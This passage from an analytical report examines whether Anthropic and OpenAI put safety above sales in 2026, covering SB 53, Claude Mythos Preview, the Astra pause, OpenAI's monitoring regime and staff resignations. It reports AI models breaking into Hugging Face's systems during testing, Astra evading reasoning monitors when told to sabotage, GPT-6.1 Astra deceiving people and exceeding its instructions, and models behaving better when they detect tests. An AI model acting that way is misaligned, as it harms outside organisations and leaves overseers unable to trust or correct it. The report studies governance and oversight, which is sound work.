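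In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company may have changed its mind about the value of outside rules. It may also have wanted to repair its reputation, or to see its competitors bound by the same requirements.

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have fined any developer for breaking its own framework, and no comparable European case seems to have become public. The Midas Project's accusations therefore remain untested. Developers have had less than a year to see how the state will enforce SB 53, so their conduct so far mostly shows how they respond to the possibility of enforcement.

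The lawsuit may produce better evidence about OpenAI than any published framework. In its complaint, California blames an internal culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are one side's allegations, but if the court orders OpenAI to hand over its test records and internal messages, they could show who knew that the test environment was weak, whether anyone asked to delay the tests, and what answer they got.

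## What AI laboratories did when safety was costly

Internal records would best show whether a laboratory gives up money or time for safety, but outsiders can see some of the results. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back models they could have sold. That year, several people who had worked on safety at these companies resigned and warned that the companies were taking too many risks.

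### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Anthropic's published policy probably did not force this decision, since the policy's remaining promises to delay did not depend on a model's hacking ability. SB 53 did not require the restriction either. The decision therefore suggests that Anthropic would give up some sales without being ordered to, but nothing obliges it to do the same with its next model.

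Anthropic lost about two months of general sales because of the restriction, though outsiders can only guess how much revenue that was. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the June release "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

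Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic had therefore not invented the danger, though it may have welcomed the attention.

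### OpenAI's pause on Astra

This case is easier to follow because OpenAI published an account of each stage of its work on Astra, a model it was developing that summer. Several pauses overlapped, and some followed the Hugging Face incident in July, in which other OpenAI models broke into an outside company's systems during testing.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Disclosed the Hugging Face incident and stopped some uses of its models in research |
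| 7 August | Announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused some work on it |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 21 August | Asked California to extend SB 53 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level |
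| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

An internal rule clearly applied here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, even if the company has no plans to release it. A model is at that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

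OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra. It paused all internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI thus applied the rule while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. In February, in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, it had chosen the reading that required fewer safeguards. This time it resisted pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold, the same kind of pressure Karnofsky had described at Anthropic.

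No law specifically ordered the pause, although ignoring the rule might have created a legal risk under SB 53, because OpenAI's legal document draws on the Preparedness Framework. The decision still depended on the company's leaders. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the framework allows the leaders to reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The leaders accepted a pause of some weeks, but it is unknown whether they would have accepted one of six months.

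OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. Many other research tasks stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for them. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

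The delay to Astra itself is harder to measure. OpenAI released it only 27 days after announcing the pause and had not published a planned release date. On the day of the announcement, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

OpenAI also took on a lasting burden by expanding its monitoring. Before the summer it had monitored only some of the training and testing in which models could use tools, for example to run code. It now requires monitoring for all such work with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had rated below Critical. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they raise a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects staff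 to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed that something is wrong.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. This is stronger evidence of commitment than a new policy document, because the monitoring uses computing power every day and is part of the research itself. It also goes further than the rule that prompted the Astra pause, because it covers models below the Critical level. But OpenAI introduced it within weeks of a serious incident, when almost any company would be careful. It would be stronger evidence if the company still ran the monitoring two years later, with a competitor ahead and no recent accident.

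### What OpenAI released in September

OpenAI at first restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned that the released model's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. These limits made the product less convenient for customers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives evidence that the weeks of extra work had some effect. In a test modelled on the July incident, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting but off-limits targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself and had a product to sell, although it also published less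 flattering results.

The most important of these concerned monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When researchers told Astra to sabotage a task, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI released it anyway, arguing that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. That may have been reasonable, but the company went ahead while a safeguard it had just made compulsory was becoming less reliable. Within a week of the release, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned that laboratories might need to slow down, partly for this reason.

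### The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

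It is less clear which rule led OpenAI to cancel the release, but the decision was probably based on its newer standards. In August, OpenAI said that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and needed an approach broader than the Preparedness Framework. By September it had also introduced an alignment test that Astra and similar models had to pass before staff could use them internally. SB 53 did not require the cancellation, because it sets no limit on how often a model may deceive people.

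The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was meant to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But customers already had plenty of new products. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so OpenAI lost one launch and perhaps a month or two. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

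The decision to drop GPT-6.1 is weaker evidence of internalisation than it first appears, because a model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Safety staff and sales staff could have agreed to drop it for different reasons. The halted training runs and the monitoring are better evidence, because customers would hardly have noticed if OpenAI had done without them.

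### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

California's government said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it without being legally required to, though Hugging Face might have made the break-in public itself.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or testing. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and protect their systems better throughout development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asked governments to require developers, and the businesses that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control.

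The company was already paying for much of what a new law would require, so the law would mostly add to its competitors' costs. This commercial motive for supporting the law is compatible with a sincere one, because a laboratory that believes in an expensive safeguard may not be able to afford it for long unless its rivals pay for it too.

The proposal was also narrow. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. A model that deceived its own developers without attacking anyone else, as GPT-6.1 seems to have done, might not count as one.

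### Other reasons to hold a model back

Fear of lawsuits explains OpenAI's caution better than Anthropic's. After July, OpenAI knew that its models had harmed another company and that California's attorney general was investigating. If it had then released a model that its own tests had found deceptive, and that model had caused damage, the test results would have been powerful evidence against it in court. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, months before either company disclosed a break-in of this kind.

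Government pressure probably mattered too, but not all of it favoured caution. The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and it briefed companies in the week OpenAI announced the Astra pause. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration "voluntarily", which suggests nobody ordered the delay. Still, a company that expects the government to review its models has a reason to look careful. But in September President Trump dismissed calls for an industry slowdown as a "hoax", so OpenAI had little reason to think cancelling GPT-6.1 would please him.

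Concern for reputation more easily explains how OpenAI announced the Astra pause than why it dropped GPT-6.1. The company gave the Astra news to Axios first, and buyers could see from the "Critical" rating that the model was powerful as well as dangerous. The Wall Street Journal broke the news about GPT-6.1, and OpenAI then had to explain that its latest model was deceptive. OpenAI might still have looked worse if the public had discovered the problem after release.

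These pressures could all have acted at once, and together they could explain most of what OpenAI did after July. They explain less about Mythos, where the main rival explanation is advertising. Neither company has yet faced the hardest test, which would be holding back its best model for many months while a competitor sold something better.

### David Robinson's resignation

Five days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1, David Robinson, a member of its safety team, published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the policy behind the Astra pause, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

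Robinson complained that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next and was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". But he also wrote, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

He traced this to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that they grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted laboratories to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

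OpenAI replied it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

Both accounts fit the events of that summer. OpenAI stopped work at some expense, but largely after something had gone wrong. OpenAI wrote that its later tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The company therefore already had protections that it had not fully applied to its own research. One reason was that researchers had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Robinson's criticism applies less well to GPT-6.1, because OpenAI found that problem before any customer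 used the model.

Robinson also argued that the debate had to go beyond particular rules and new laws to the companies' culture, according to a Ukrainian account of the resignation, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026). In effect, he was saying that OpenAI had implemented its safety process without fully internalising it. His comparison with nuclear power complicates this point, however, because American nuclear operators policed one another with the backing of a powerful federal regulator.

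### Earlier departures and dismissals

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how to control highly capable AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute". He added that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare reported. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

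Leike's complaint about computing power is especially useful because it concerns a specific promise and a measurable resource. Lawfare concluded at the time that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of that claim, at least as a description of the company two years later.

Another group of departures came in February 2026. Memorandum, a newsletter, reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning about global risks, and that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed a vice-president who disagreed with plans for an "adult mode". The researcher Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described people responsible for safety guardrails as walking away from their jobs.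 Counting all of these departures together exaggerates how much the people involved agreed, because objecting to advertising is different from objecting to a broken safety rule.

The same caution applies to forecasts of disaster. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic in September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who later became chief scientist at Britain's AI safety institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Someone with this view can still think a laboratory follows its own procedures well, and object instead to building the technology at all.

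OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bot Mutiny. Nobody has reported a link to Robinson's resignation. The dismissals might have protected the public if the researchers leaked information that could help attackers, but would discourage others from speaking up if the researchers were trying to warn people about a danger. The reported facts do not settle which is closer to the truth.

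### Staff concerns in November

In late November, Axios reported on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* summarises the report. Researchers and executives disagreed over how fast to develop AI, and some staff accused managers of putting the race with competitors above safety. Some researchers thought people could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training.

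Researchers were mainly concerned about models that the companies used internally and had not released. Holding back a release does little about these models, although the training pause and new monitoring at OpenAI do apply to them. Researchers also said that models could increasingly recognise a test and behave better during it, which would weaken every decision based on such tests. OpenAI's staff could fully believe in the release rules and follow them faithfully, yet still approve a dangerous model because it had behaved well during testing.

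After Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a laboratory can move quickly and still be careful. He promised that neither commercial nor political pressure would make Anthropic train or release models faster before it was sure that they were safe and that people could control them. New shareholders may soon test that promise.

### What resignations can show

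People who resign over safety usually give up a good salary and a place in a field they care about, so it is reasonable to believe they are sincere. They may also know things that are not in any published framework. Robinson saw 12 launches as an insider, so his description of hurried work is more credible than an outsider's guess.

The number of resignations is a poor measure of a laboratory's safety culture, because the people who resign tend to be the unhappy ones. Colleagues who think the company is careful tend to stay and say nothing in public, and so do some who are worried but own shares or hope to change things from within. A laboratory with a strong safety culture might even have more resignations than a careless one, because it has hired more people who would leave over a broken promise. Departing employees' accounts of particular decisions are more useful evidence.

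When staff leave to expose an organisation's culture, their departure can also change it. The budget agency's recruits changed practice there because they stayed. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees after only three and a half years there. Rapid hiring partly explains this, but new staff will still have fewer colleagues who remember why a rule exists. There may also be few safety staff to begin with. In March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

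All this testimony comes from people who chose to speak or whom journalists managed to reach, not from an independent survey of a laboratory's whole staff. The AI Safety Index questionnaire isn't such a survey either, because companies answer it on their own behalf. Outsiders could learn more by surveying employees confidentially, including the engineers who build the products, and repeating the survey after a year. They could ask whether each employee had seen a colleague delay a launch over a safety concern, and what happened to that colleague afterwards.
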